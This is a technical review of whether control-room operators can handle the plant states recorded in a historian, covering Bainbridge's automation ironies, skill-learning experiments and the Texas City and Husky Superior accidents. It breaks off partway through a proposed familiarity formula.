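Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that operators mostly don't learn to control a process by monitoring it. She was writing about plants where automatic systems handle normal production and operators take over when something goes wrong. In her account, people learn a process only by acting on their knowledge and seeing whether it worked, and someone who monitors a controller all shift gets little chance to do this. She also reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

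Her paper draws on other people's studies and contains no experiment of her own. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, tested something close to her claim. Eighteen people either controlled a moving display or monitored it. The skill they gained by controlling carried over to monitoring, but not the reverse.

Kessel and Wickens describe the task in *The Internal Model*, an earlier conference report on an experiment of the same design. A target wandered across a small screen, and the participant used a hand control to keep a cursor on it. From time to time the cursor's response changed abruptly, so that the participant had to think much further ahead to keep it steady. Participants pressed a trigger as soon as they noticed a change. In the monitoring version, a simulated autopilot moved the cursor, and the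 participant only had to watch for changes. The students worked for six days in three groups.

| Days 1 to 3 | Days 4 to 6 | How well they noticed changes in days 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Monitored | Better than people monitoring for the first time |
| Monitored | Controlled | Better than first-time controllers on the first test day, no better on the second |
| Monitored | Monitored | No better than people monitoring for the first time |

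Students in control noticed changes faster and more accurately than those monitoring, probably in part because they could feel the change through the hand control. Students who controlled first lost that cue when the autopilot took over, but they still did better than those who had only monitored. The first three days of monitoring didn't make the monitoring-only group better at it, which should worry managers of highly automated plants.

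The experiment measured how well people noticed a change, so it doesn't directly show how well a former monitor can hold a process steady. The groups were also very small. The reported statistics imply six students in each, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. The benefit of controlling first was barely significant, with an F statistic of 5.19 where 4.96 was needed. The benefit of monitoring first was not significant, but there was a sizeable difference on the first test day. Watching probably taught these students less than controlling did, but there is too little data to conclude that it taught them nothing.

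An older experiment suggests that people can learn a good deal, within limits, by watching a process being controlled. Umbers (1976), in *A Study of Cognitive Skills in Complex Systems*, describes how Brigham and Laios (1975) had people control a laboratory process called "leaky cans". Some participants could see what was happening between the input and the output, and some also received instructions about how the process worked. The group with both did best, and outperformed an automatic controller. Another group, which had watched the automatic controller, did almost as well as the best group while they stayed on the path the controller would have taken, but their performance deteriorated when they left it. A chart recorder showing the history of the process made practically no difference, which gives some reason to doubt that operators will learn a plant by scrolling through historian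 trends.

There is a simple reason why watching should have this limit. Suppose a deviation $x$ from the target becomes $ax + bu$ one step later, where $u$ is the correction, $a$ describes what the process does when left alone, and $b$ is the strength of its response. If the controller always applies $u = -kx$, the watcher only ever sees

$$x_{\text{next}} = (a - bk)\,x.$$

Suppose $k = 1$ and the deviation halves at every step. This fits both a process with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, in which a deviation stays the same size if nobody acts, and a process with $a = 1.5$ and $b = 1$, in which it grows by half at every step. An operator could soon tell the two apart by making a few moves of their own, but might not be able to after four years of watching a controller that never varied its response. The same problem arises for a model trained on those records, which may be why the ordinary cost network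 that Durkin and colleagues tested went wrong.

Brigham and Laios's result therefore gives some support for treating coverage as evidence of operator familiarity, even when the data come from years of automatic running. A support constraint keeps an optimizer near paths that it or its predecessors have taken, and a crew that has watched those paths may cope reasonably well on them. But operators seldom take over during normal operation. If a feed pump fails and the temperature starts to climb, the plant is leaving the only paths the crew has watched.

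Following a computer's advice falls somewhere between watching a process and controlling it. Bainbridge thought that operators following advice would react more slowly than if they had worked out the moves themselves, and that they would get no practice in being "intelligent", but she offers no measurements. Umbers describes an experiment by Duncan (1974) on fault-finding, in which people who developed their own plan later remembered the skill better, and applied it better elsewhere, than people trained with a decision tree. If process control is similar, an operator who spends a year entering DeepThermal's recommended settings will learn less than one who spends the year choosing them. ABB's mined workflows might have the same drawback for novices who only follow the steps.

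### How far skill extends beyond practised states

Much of the evidence on this comes from an imaginary sugar factory. Dienes and Fahey, in *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*, asked 20 volunteers to bring the factory's output to 9,000 tons and keep it there by choosing how many workers to employ, from 100 to 1,200. On each trial $n$ the computer calculated the output as

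$$P_n = 2W_n - P_{n-1} + N,$$

where $P$ is in thousands of tons, $W$ is in hundreds of workers, and $N$ is $-1$, 0 or 1 at random. A choice counted as correct if the output landed within 1,000 tons of the target. The ideal work force is always halfway between the present output and the target, so at 5,000 tons the right answer is 700 workers.

The volunteers made 80 choices and got an average of 8.2 right in the first 40 and 13.0 in the second 40. Dienes and Fahey then asked them what they would do at each of the 12 possible levels of output, and gave no feedback. The volunteers were right 26% of the time at levels they had met in training and 7% of the time at levels they had not. Random choices would be right 12.5% of the time. A person who had discovered the halfway rule would have done as well at the new levels as at the old ones.

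The gap may partly reflect a habit that people brought to the task. Someone who thinks that 9,000 tons must need 900 workers, and always answers 900, will be right at 8,000, 9,000 and 10,000 tons. People aiming for 9,000 are also likely to have seen those levels before. Such a habit is a harder explanation to apply to two experiments that Dienes and Fahey published in 1995. When a situation came up again, people tended to repeat answers that had worked there, and repeated wrong answers less often. A fixed habit would lead them to repeat both equally. After training, people did no better than chance in new situations.

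These results suggest that the operator-familiar region could be smaller than the set of states an operator has controlled. If an operator has struggled at a certain production rate ten times without finding settings that worked, the historian contains ten episodes of manual control there, but the operator may have no good response to recall.

Skill may not spread very far between neighbouring states, either. A volunteer who knew a correct answer for 4,000 or 6,000 tons and copied it at 5,000 would have been right about half the time. The 7% at new levels is far lower, although many of the new levels may have been at the extremes, where the volunteers had no good answers nearby to copy.

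People also find this kind of skill hard to put into words. Dienes and Fahey describe a study by Stanley and colleagues (1989), who asked learners after every ten trials to explain fully how to do the task, then gave the explanations to other people to follow. Learners' performance sometimes improved suddenly, but their explanations helped others only if given at least four blocks (40 trials) after the improvement. An engineer who interviews a newly competent operator may therefore hear very little about how the operator does the task.

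Operators' sense of what they know may be unreliable as well. Dienes and Fahey's volunteers were somewhat better than chance at recognising which levels they had met. But recognising a level had no detectable connection with answering it correctly, and a reanalysis of the 1995 data gave the same result. An operator may correctly remember having seen a situation and still not know what to do, or may respond correctly without remembering when they learned the response.

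### Instance-based learning

Dienes and Fahey explain their results with a look-up table, an idea from earlier work by Broadbent and colleagues. The learner stores situations with the actions that worked in them, and in a new situation uses the action from the most similar one. Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere (2003) developed a general theory along these lines in *Instance-based learning in dynamic decision making*. In their theory, an instance consists of a situation, the decision a person made in it, and the decision's utility, or how good its result was. In a new situation, the person retrieves similar instances and favours the decision with the highest expected utility. Once the result is known, the person stores a new instance and updates the utilities of the similar old ones.

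An instance closely resembles one of the recorded transitions used in offline reinforcement learning. If people learn mainly by storing instances, a historian contains roughly the experience from which an operator's skill is built, and the distance from a situation to the nearest record gives a sensible first guess at whether that skill applies. This is probably the best theoretical argument for treating coverage as familiarity.

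But the instances in the theory are in one person's memory. Let $d(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the nearest record in the historian, and let $d_j(x)$ be the distance to the nearest state that operator $j$ has controlled. Since operator $j$'s experience at the plant is only part of the record,

$$d(x) \le d_j(x).$$

The historian can show that a state is far from anything any operator there has done, but showing that it is close to what a particular operator has done requires identifying that operator's records. In a plant where MPC has held a high production rate for four years, $d(x)$ may be almost zero for every state at that rate while $d_j(x)$ is large for every member of the crew.

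In *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, Gonzalez and Quesada (2003) used a personal distance of this kind to study learning in a simulated water plant. The plant has 22 tanks, each with two pumps, and the operator must move all the water through before a series of deadlines. Only five pumps can run at once, and each needs a ten-minute pause after use. Sixty-four students each completed 18 eight-minute runs over three days. In preliminary experiments, people processed about 76% of the water in time on their first run and levelled off at about 95% after more than 50 runs.

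For each decision, Gonzalez and Quesada calculated how similar it was to the same student's corresponding decision in the previous run. They combined the time of the decision with the amount of water in the tank, counting each gallon as two minutes. Leaving out a small weight for older runs, the formula is

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{|(t + 2w) - (t' + 2w')|}{480},$$

where $t$ and $w$ are the time in minutes and the water in gallons in the present run, and $t'$ and $w'$ are the same quantities in the previous one. One student first opened a pump on a certain tank at 6:30 with 27 gallons in it. In the second run the student did so at 2:52 with 15 gallons, for a similarity of 0.50, and in the third at 2:27 with 10 gallons, for a similarity of 0.92.

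Decisions became more similar with practice, and students whose decisions were more similar on average tended to process more of the water. Similarity accounted for only about 18% of the variation in performance between students. The relationship doesn't establish that recognising situations improved performance. A student who happened to find a good plan early would have good reason to repeat it, and would then score high on both similarity and performance. Consistent with this, good performers made similar decisions from the early runs onwards.

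The choice of features matters when computing familiarity from plant data. Gonzalez and Quesada found that similarity depended more on the combination of many task features than on any one of them. An operator could therefore need different memories for two states with nearly the same load and temperature if the catalyst is fresh in one and old in the other. Gonzalez (2023) describes the theory as precise in some respects and still vague in others, and an engineer could not use it to calculate how different a state must be from past ones before an operator's experience stops being useful.

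### When people can go beyond their experience

An operator with a good causal understanding of the plant may not need to remember a similar situation. Someone who knows the halfway rule in the sugar factory can handle any level of output on the first attempt. Bainbridge makes the related point that a plant operator can invent a workable strategy for an unusual situation only with adequate knowledge of the process.

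Experiments on teaching people how a process works have had mixed results. Umbers reviews four.

| Process | What the learners received | Effect on their control |
|---|---|---|
| Water bath | A scientific account of the apparatus | Markedly worse than with no information |
| Air mixer | A scientific account of the apparatus | No better than with no information |
| "Leaky cans" | Instructions about the plant's structure and dynamics | Better, but not significantly |
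| Paper machine | Teaching about the system, with examples of the plant's responses | Better |

Brigham and Laios suggested that the water bath and the air mixer were too simple for detailed information to help. Umbers thought that both were difficult because of how they responded over time, and that learners might have benefited from being told about this. The paper-machine study fits this view, because its learners were working operators who saw how the machine responded. If Umbers is right, knowing that the temperature will keep rising for ten minutes after the steam valve closes helps an operator more than knowing the equations for heat transfer.

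Knowledge of this kind could let an operator do better than a data-driven model. In the two-campaign plant, the model's predictions change smoothly through 70% load, where the second feed pump has to start. An operator who knows about the pump would expect a jump in flow and could prepare for it, even without ever having run the plant at 75%. The operator might therefore be safer than the optimizer at 75% load, although that load is outside the operator-familiar region as defined. The region is best thought of as the states where there is direct evidence that operators can cope, since they may also be able to cope in others.

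It is uncertain how far skill in controlling one process transfers to others. Umbers cites Crossman's (1960) conclusion that operators could not move from one process to another without relearning. He also describes a distillation column experiment in which operators with five years' experience of the plant began with fixed ideas about how to handle it, whichever displays they had, and adapted only gradually. However, people who had learned a difficult version of the water bath did quite well on an easy one. People who practised the easy version before the difficult one did better on some trials than people who practised only the difficult version.

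The water-bath result suggests that practice under varied conditions helps, even when some of the conditions are easier than those that matter. If so, an optimizer that holds the plant close to one best operating point would reduce both the amount of manual practice and its value. A crew that takes over for an hour every month, always at the same load and temperature, would get good at running the plant under those conditions but might learn little about how it responds at other loads and temperatures.

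### How skill fades

Bainbridge was particularly concerned about what she called the refinements of gain and timing, meaning how far to move a control and when. An experienced operator brings the plant's output smoothly to a new value with very few moves, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. She argued that a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now be inexperienced.

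A small calculation shows how a fading sense of gain can cause oscillation. Suppose that opening a coolant valve by 1% lowers the temperature by $g$ degrees, and that the operator remembers the effect as $\hat g$ degrees. At each step, the operator makes the move that should remove the whole error $e$. What remains is

$$e_{\text{next}} = \left(1 - \frac{g}{\hat g}\right) e.$$

If the operator remembers the effect correctly, one move removes the error. If they remember it as 70% of its true size, each move overshoots and leaves an error 43% as large in the opposite direction, so the temperature settles after a few swings. At 50%, the temperature keeps swinging by the same amount, and at 40% each swing is 50% larger than the last. Overestimating the effect is safer here, since an operator who remembers it as twice its true size removes half the remaining error with each move.

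Timing errors can do similar damage. If an operator corrects the full error, sees little change and corrects it again before the first move has taken effect, the process will overshoot by as much as the original error. Umbers reports that Attwood (1970) found that paper machine operators did not wait long enough for their moves to work. In a laboratory task with a similar delay, people did better when Attwood allowed them only one move every five minutes.

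Bainbridge adds that an operator who is out of practice has trouble interpreting the result of a control move. If the temperature swings afterwards, the cause could be a plant fault or a misjudged move, and the operator has to work out which while correcting the swing. Both explanations are plausible at a takeover because something is usually wrong with the plant already. She concludes that an operator taking over needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

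She expected knowledge to fade too, because people retrieve it more efficiently if they use it often. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled results from many earlier experiments and found that losses grew with the time since people had last practised, and were larger on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. An operator returning to manual control might therefore recover the feel of a valve sooner than the ability to diagnose why the reactor is warming up.

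None of this gives a rate of forgetting that a plant could apply to its own crew. Measuring such a rate properly requires control over who practises and when. Wijlens, Zaal and Pool trained 38 complete novices to keep a simulated aircraft's roll and pitch steady, divided them into three groups matched on performance, and retested one group after six months without practice. A plant can hardly forbid an operator to touch a control for six months. An operator who had not touched one reactor's coolant valve for six months would not be comparable to those novices either, because the operator would have watched the reactor every shift and adjusted other valves.

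Bainbridge proposed that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift to maintain their skills, or practise on a simulator if that is not possible. She wrote that a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

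Short periods of manual control may provide less practice than they seem to. At Yokkaichi, operators used to adjust the tower's two valves about every 15 minutes, so half an hour of manual control per shift would allow about two adjustments. But the crew would gain experience of exactly the states where the optimizer had put the plant. This could extend the operator-familiar region to follow the optimizer, at least in steady production. Start-ups and upsets don't occur every shift, so operators would have to practise them on a simulator or wait for the next one.

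Practice doesn't give an operator up-to-date knowledge of the plant, either. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. They built up predictions and plans that they could not have got from a single reading. An operator who has been monitoring may have few of these when the optimizer fails. Even someone who ran the plant by hand in the same state last week would then have to take the first actions with minimal information.

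### From students to control-room crews

The students in these experiments had very little practice by industrial standards. The water plant task consisted of 18 eight-minute runs, less than two and a half hours in total, and the sugar factory task involved 80 decisions. Both tasks therefore show how people begin to learn a process, and an operator with 15 years' experience may control one differently.

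Umbers describes several signs that learners move from reacting to predicting. In the air-mixer experiment, beginners followed the temperature closely and overshot in both directions. Later they closed the valve, waited, opened it fully, waited again and finished with a slight correction. When sharing power among electric furnaces, people with more practice anticipated changes that had surprised beginners. If learners do gradually make this shift, experiments on beginners could exaggerate how closely skill is tied to particular states.

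Umbers's own experiments suggest that this transition takes a long time. He had novices operate a simplified simulation of a regional gas grid and gave some of them information that should have helped them predict demand, but it made no difference to their performance. When he doubled the number of trials, the novices made more predictions but still could not use the extra information effectively.

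He also put experienced gas controllers on a simulator and found that they behaved much as they did at work, with small adjustments because the simulated task was harder. This supports the use of simulators, at least when the participants already know the job. But findings from one control job may not apply to another. When Umbers analysed what controllers said aloud as they worked, predicting and deciding made up 88% of goal-directed activity on the gas grid but only 32% on the electricity grid.

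Skill can be hard to study in real operators because routine work may not reveal it. Umbers reports that Spencer (1962) looked for differences between operators at a liquid washing plant and found them only under abnormal conditions, which were too rare for a proper comparison. The same problem would affect estimates of skill from a historian's ordinary production data, where a veteran and a novice may look alike for months.

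A count of interventions could even rank operators in the wrong order. An experienced operator reaches a new setpoint in fewer moves than a novice, who makes repeated corrections. If an analyst treats each entry in the audit trail as one unit of practice, the novice will appear to be gaining experience faster. That may be true, but the analyst can't tell from the count which of them should take over when the optimizer fails.

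### Regularity and feedback

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, named two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues reliably indicate what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with good feedback. An operator who senses that a reactor is about to run away may well be right if both conditions hold, but may feel just as confident and be wrong if either fails.

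A historian can provide good evidence about the first condition. If similar states and moves have led to similar results over several years, the process is regular in those states. An accurate model is also evidence of regularity, since nothing can predict an erratic process well. Model validity bears on operator skill to this extent, because operators would struggle to learn anything dependable in a state where no model can predict the plant.

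But operators have to be able to perceive the regularity in the process. The test separator at the Canadian oil sands site was fairly regular for an analyst who could sort the data by well pair, but it seemed unpredictable to operators whose trend display did not show which pair was connected.

The historian is much weaker evidence of the second condition. It records that a valve moved and that the temperature fell 40 minutes later, but the operator may have been on the phone when it fell, or may have attributed the fall to something else. With an audit trail and a roster, an analyst could at least check whether the person who made a move was still on duty when its effect appeared. If a plant has 12-hour shifts, its process takes two hours to respond, and operators make moves evenly throughout the shift, about 17% of moves will take effect after the shift has ended. The next crew will see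 the effect, perhaps without knowing who moved the valve or why, while a model trained on the historian has data on both the move and its result.

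## Start-ups, shutdowns and rare states in accident investigations

Accident investigators often establish facts that are missing from a plant's historian, such as who was at the controls, how often they had done the job before, and what they thought was happening. Their findings can be used to check roughly whether operators could handle the states the historian had recorded. At Texas City in 2005, crews had carried out the same start-up 18 times in five years. At Superior, Wisconsin, in 2018, the operators in charge were for the first time shutting their unit down for a turnaround, a planned maintenance stop.

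### Nineteen start-ups of one tower

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were starting up a raffinate splitter, a 170-foot distillation tower that separates a hydrocarbon mixture into light and heavy parts. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) studied the day of the explosion and five years of computer records. According to its report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators pumped liquid into the tower for more than three hours while the valve that should have let it out at the bottom was closed.

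The tower's level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. It worked by buoyancy, so once the liquid had risen past the span, the reading fell as the liquid warmed and became less dense. The screen showed 8.4 feet of liquid at 11:50 a.m., when there were 98, and 7.9 feet at 1:04 p.m., when there were 158. Ten minutes later, liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower, and its weight helped force open the relief valves. The liquid then filled a drum with an open stack, shot out of the top of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited.

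The board operator, who ran the tower from the control room, had six years' experience at the board and had been through four start-ups in the previous five years. When he began circulating liquid that morning, the transmitter read 97%, which he thought was normal. The procedure called for 50%, but he could not recall a start-up with a level that low. He also thought it normal for the reading to fall as the tower heated up.

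The records largely bear him out. They cover 19 start-ups, including the one that ended in the explosion.

| | Written procedure | All 19 start-ups | 23 March 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid level | 50% of the transmitter's span | Above the span in 15, and for over an hour in 8 | 158 feet, with a reading of 78% |
| Pressure (psi) | Alarm at 32 | Above the alarm setting in 14, and above 40 in 9 | 33 at 12:41 p.m., 63 at 1:14 p.m. |
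| Heating rate (°F per hour) | At most 50 | Above 100 in most, and above 150 in 6 | 73 |
| Temperature of liquid returning from the furnace (°F) | 275 | Above 275 in most, and above 290 in 5 | Up to 307 |

Only one of the 19 start-ups kept the level within the transmitter's span and the pressure within its alarm limits. On the day of the explosion, the crew heated the tower faster than the procedure allowed but more slowly than in most recorded start-ups. BP had not investigated any of the earlier 18. EHS Today reported a preliminary count of 16 previous start-ups, eight of which had reached at least double the normal pressure.

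Operators kept the level high because it tended to swing during start-up, and if it fell too far, the furnace could lose its flow of liquid. That would shut the furnace down and could damage its tubes. Operators often put the bottom valve in manual to reduce the swings. Over the 19 start-ups, the tower spent more than 50 hours above its high-level alarm setting and slightly more than five hours below its low-level one. The CSB concluded that operators knew the risks of a low level but not those of a high one.

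The crews had learned from practice that a low level stopped the start-up, while a high level set off an alarm but the start-up usually continued. They had plenty of experience with high levels, but it was misleading because they had no indication of how close the tower was to overflowing. A sight glass that might have helped had been unreadable for several years.

A short run of safe start-ups is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If each start-up above the transmitter's span had the same independent chance $p$ of disaster, the chance of $n$ safe ones in a row would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest risk that is still reasonably plausible given the record. That risk is 19% for the 14 earlier start-ups above the span, and 53% for the four that the board operator had been through, even if all four went above the span.

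Longer experience did not help either. A supervisor with 20 years on the unit left that morning because of a family emergency. When he called shortly after 1 p.m., he suggested opening a bypass valve to relieve the pressure. Neither he nor anyone else raised the possibility that the tower was overfull.

### What a limit on recorded states would have allowed

Box bounds drawn around the earlier start-ups would probably have allowed this one to continue until shortly before the relief valves opened, because the level reading, the heating rate and, until then, the pressure all lay within ranges that the tower had reached before. The peak temperature may have been a new high. A hull would probably have allowed most of the morning's operation too, though checking this would require the full records. All of this is inference, because nobody fitted a hull or density limit to them.

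The data used to set a density limit would have determined whether it excluded high level readings. The 50 hours above the high-level alarm setting average about 2.6 hours per start-up, so high readings were ordinary in start-up records, but they make up only about 0.1% of the five years. If a boundary had been fitted to the whole record with Schweidtmann and colleagues' 3% allowance for outliers, it could have excluded all 50 hours. Operators would then have had little reason to heed it, because it would have excluded readings from the uneventful start-ups as well as the fatal one.

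A more basic problem is that the historian stored the transmitter's reading, and the transmitter could not register the height of liquid above its span. The readings could be much the same at 10 feet and at 158 feet. Coverage around a reading of 80% might therefore look good even if almost none of it came from a nearly full tower. A model trained on these records could also learn what the operators had learned, that the reading drops as the tower heats up. The model and the crew would then have been wrong for the same reason, and their agreement would have been falsely reassuring.

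Engineers could have built a better warning from the stored flows. About 20,000 barrels a day were entering the tower, and the outflow meter, which was wrong, showed about 4,100 leaving at the bottom. A limit on the accumulated difference might have stopped the filling, although earlier crews had also overfilled the tower, so the data from those start-ups would have included some of the same difference. BP had software for comparing readings with operating limits, but the software had no upper limit for this tower's level, and nobody had activated its reports to managers.

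A count of manual hours would also have been misleading, because the bottom valve was in manual but stayed closed for three hours. The operator was, in effect, taking over a state created by another crew instead of by software. The night shift had filled the tower to about 13 feet, above the transmitter's span, and left a one-line log entry. He took the entry to mean that only the tower contained liquid, but the heat exchangers and piping were full too.

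Draining the overfull tower was the right correction, but it also helped push liquid over the top, an effect that past practice could not have prepared the operator for. He began opening the bottom valve at 12:42, but no liquid flowed out until 12:59. The hot liquid then passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed. This heated the upper part of the tower faster and made the liquid there expand.

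### A shutdown every five years

At the Husky refinery in Superior, by contrast, the operators had hardly any experience of the procedure they were carrying out. On 26 April 2018 they were shutting down a fluid catalytic cracking unit, which uses a hot powdered catalyst to break heavy oil into lighter products. The catalyst circulates between a reactor that contains hydrocarbons and a regenerator that contains air. An explosion and the fires that followed sent 36 people for medical attention and caused about $550 million in damage.

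According to the CSB's *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022), the standard way to keep air and hydrocarbons apart during a shutdown is to feed steam into the reactor and keep the reactor at a higher pressure than the equipment on either side, so that any leak carries steam outwards. Husky's procedure was to do the reverse and keep the regenerator "a couple pounds higher" than the reactor. Air passed through a worn valve into the reactor and on into equipment full of hydrocarbons. Oxygen built up there, and material inside that could ignite on contact with air then set off the mixture.

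Husky scheduled turnarounds about every five years, while the operators the CSB interviewed typically moved to a new post every two or three years. The board operator had been in his post since February 2017. The acting head operator helping him had four years' experience at the board, all since the previous turnaround in 2013. Neither had shut the unit down for a turnaround before. A manager advising them had not worked at a console since 1994. Head operators with more board experience were doing other turnaround work.

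The timing of board assignments and turnarounds partly explains this lack of experience. If an operator spends two to three years at the board and turnarounds come five years apart, each spell has a 40% to 60% chance of including one turnaround and cannot include two. On this schedule, anyone who runs a turnaround shutdown from the board is doing so for the first time, however well the refinery is staffed. Operators can pass on what they learned only if managers bring former board operators back to help or give people somewhere else to practise. Husky had no simulator, and one operator told investigators that shutdowns and start-ups were "a small part" of the training.

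Husky could not supply data from earlier shutdowns, so we can again only infer what a limit would have allowed. If engineers had trained a model only on normal production, as they often do, both a hull limit and a density limit would probably have excluded the shutdown soon after it began. That would have been a fair warning about the model, but operators still had to shut the unit down, and neither limit would have given them guidance on how to do it.

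Adding earlier shutdowns to the data might have made matters worse. Let $\Delta$ be the regenerator's pressure minus the reactor's. The technology's licensor called for a negative $\Delta$. Husky's instruction implied about +2 psi, and on the day of the explosion $\Delta$ was at least +3 psi and at times as high as +10 psi. If earlier crews had followed the same instruction, their records would cluster around +2 psi. A limit fitted to those records might have ruled out +10 psi. That could have helped, because the CSB thought a smaller difference would have let air build up more slowly and might have prevented the explosion. But the limit could also have ruled out the safe, negative values, because Husky had no record of using them.

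Older records would have been a doubtful guide in any case. The leaking valve had worn during the five years since the last turnaround, so the same pressure difference could push more air through it. Husky had also changed the procedure for 2018 to reduce venting, which made oxygen more likely to accumulate. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) concludes from the accident that start-ups and shutdowns may need different safe operating limits from normal production. A plant with a turnaround only every five years would have very little data to set those limits, so it would have to rely mainly on engineering knowledge.

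That knowledge was available from the licensor, which had been providing guidance since it designed the unit in 1960, but Husky's engineers had not reviewed the shutdown procedure for at least 25 years. Outside experts had visited, mainly to improve normal operation.

### Steering away from the danger people knew

The board operator at Superior had trouble keeping the pressure steady in the main column, the large distillation tower that the reactor feeds, so he set the regenerator's pressure high to stop hydrocarbons from flowing back towards the air. In 2015, hydrocarbons had flowed backwards through a similar unit at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, and exploded. Husky's staff appeared to understand that accident, but according to the CSB they did not recognise that air could flow the other way.

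Something similar had happened at Texas City, where operators kept the level high to protect the furnace. In both cases, people avoided a danger they knew about and moved towards another that they did not. The limits operators set are therefore weaker evidence of what they can handle. If an optimizer had been running the Texas City tower, its operators might well have set a strict minimum level and a generous maximum.

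None of the operators at Texas City realised that the tower was overfilling, and the crew at Superior unknowingly let air into equipment full of hydrocarbons. If operators pass through a state without recognising it, that state doesn't belong in the operator-familiar region, even though the historian records it.

Other operators had faced both hazards before. In 1994, operators overfilled a different tower in the same unit at Texas City. They tried for 24 hours to lower the level, unaware that a blockage had stopped the outflow, while the level indicator stayed at 91%. Later that year, a similar mistake at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales led to an explosion. In December 2005, nine months after the Texas City disaster, BP overfilled a tower during a start-up at its refinery in Whiting, Indiana. A crew that had studied the earlier cases might have suspected an overfull tower even if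 it had never seen one.

### How often transients go wrong

Engineers often cite figures on how dangerous start-ups are, but the figures are hard to interpret. The CSB quotes two. Amoco, which owned the Texas City refinery before BP, analysed 15 years of operations and concluded that incidents were 10 times more likely during start-ups than during normal operation. That figure comes from an internal Amoco memo of May 1996. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, stated in a 1995 guideline that most process safety incidents happen during start-up and that they occur five times more often during start-up than during normal operation. The guideline cites a list of large property losses that the insurance broker Marsh McLennan published in 1992.

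It matters whether "more often" means more incidents per hour or more incidents in total. If a plant spends a share $p$ of its operating time starting up, and incidents are $r$ times as frequent per hour then, start-ups account for a share of all incidents equal to

$$\frac{rp}{rp + 1 - p}.$$

With $p$ at 1%, start-ups would account for about 9% of incidents if $r$ is 10 and about 5% if $r$ is 5. With $r$ at 5, they would account for most incidents only if the plant spent more than a sixth of its operating time starting up, which is implausible for a refinery unit that runs for years between turnarounds. CCPS's two statements are therefore consistent only if it meant five times as many incidents in total, in which case start-ups would account for about 83% of incidents.

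A list of large losses also leaves out small incidents, and start-ups may cause a different share of those. The figures support the view that transients are unusually dangerous. But they don't separate unfamiliar work from other hazards, such as equipment just back from maintenance, so they can't show how much of the danger comes from operators' lack of practice.

### The recoveries that investigators do not study

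Investigators choose cases because something went wrong. Suppose they found that in 80% of serious accidents, the crew had little experience of the state the plant was in. A plant manager could not infer from this how dangerous such states are, because crews may enter them hundreds of times a year and bring the plant back safely without anyone writing a report. The manager would need to know how often experienced and inexperienced crews enter these states, and how often each has an accident.

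The Texas City investigation is unusual because it also covered start-ups that ended safely. Of the 19 start-ups, 15 went above the transmitter's span, and one of these ended in an explosion. The other four stayed within the span, and none exploded. If the span had made no difference, the single explosion would still have had a 79% chance (15 in 19) of falling in the larger group. These numbers are much too small to show that overfilling was dangerous. That conclusion rests on the physics and on similar accidents elsewhere.

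The accidents also had too many other causes for us to isolate the effect of familiarity. The crew at Texas City had been working 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row, and the CSB found that fatigue had probably impaired their judgement. A second high-level alarm had failed. A rested crew with working instruments might have noticed the problem in time, even with the same experience.

The 1994 overfilling at Texas City comes closest to a documented recovery. Relief valves opened and a large amount of vapour escaped, but operators shut the unit down and sprayed the area with water until the release stopped. In August 2004, crews at another unit in the refinery did much the same after liquid escaped from a stack and a gas detector sounded. Neither was a clean recovery, because flammable or combustible material had already escaped. The crews also did not bring the units back under control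 while they were still running. They recognised the emergency once they had clear signs of it and shut down, which may be a more common skill than holding a plant steady in an unusual state.

Safe outcomes need as much scrutiny as accidents before they count as evidence of skill. The 14 earlier start-ups in which the liquid level rose above the transmitter's span all reached normal production, but during part of each one the operators could not tell how much liquid was in the tower. An analyst who counted those start-ups as successful recoveries would have placed high liquid levels well inside the operator-familiar region the day before the explosion.

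## Measuring operator familiarity separately from data coverage

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether operators perform better, or feel more confident, in states where their plant's historian holds more data. The closest studies relate performance to what operators do during an upset, or to how much they have practised recently.

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant and handle three failures. In the hardest, a temperature controller failed amid a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. From logs of the kind a historian keeps, the researchers calculated how quickly each person switched to manual, how many alarms they acknowledged and how many displays they opened. Some of these measures helped predict who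 would succeed. But they describe behaviour after the alarm, so a plant couldn't use them in advance to decide which operating conditions an optimizer may move it into.

Aviation provides a closer comparison. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 airline pilots flew an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and rely heavily on automation, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience, experience on the aircraft type or time since flight school. Like historian coverage, total experience keeps growing under automatic control. Pilots do not join fleets at random, though, so other factors may explain part of the difference.

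### A formula for familiarity

The measure below is an illustration and not an established method. It starts from plain coverage, written as a sum over the stored records $x_i$:

$$C(x) = \sum_i K(x, x_i).$$

The kernel $K$ is 1 when a record lies exactly at the state $x$ and falls towards 0 with distance. If the records come at regular intervals, $C$ amounts to the number of hours the plant has spent at or near $x$. A density threshold is a minimum value for such a sum.

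Familiarity for operator $j$ uses the same records but gives each one less weight if that operator learned little from it or learned it long ago:

$$F_j(x) = \sum_i K(x, x_i)\; a_i\; p_{ij}\; 2^{-\text{age}_i/h}.$$

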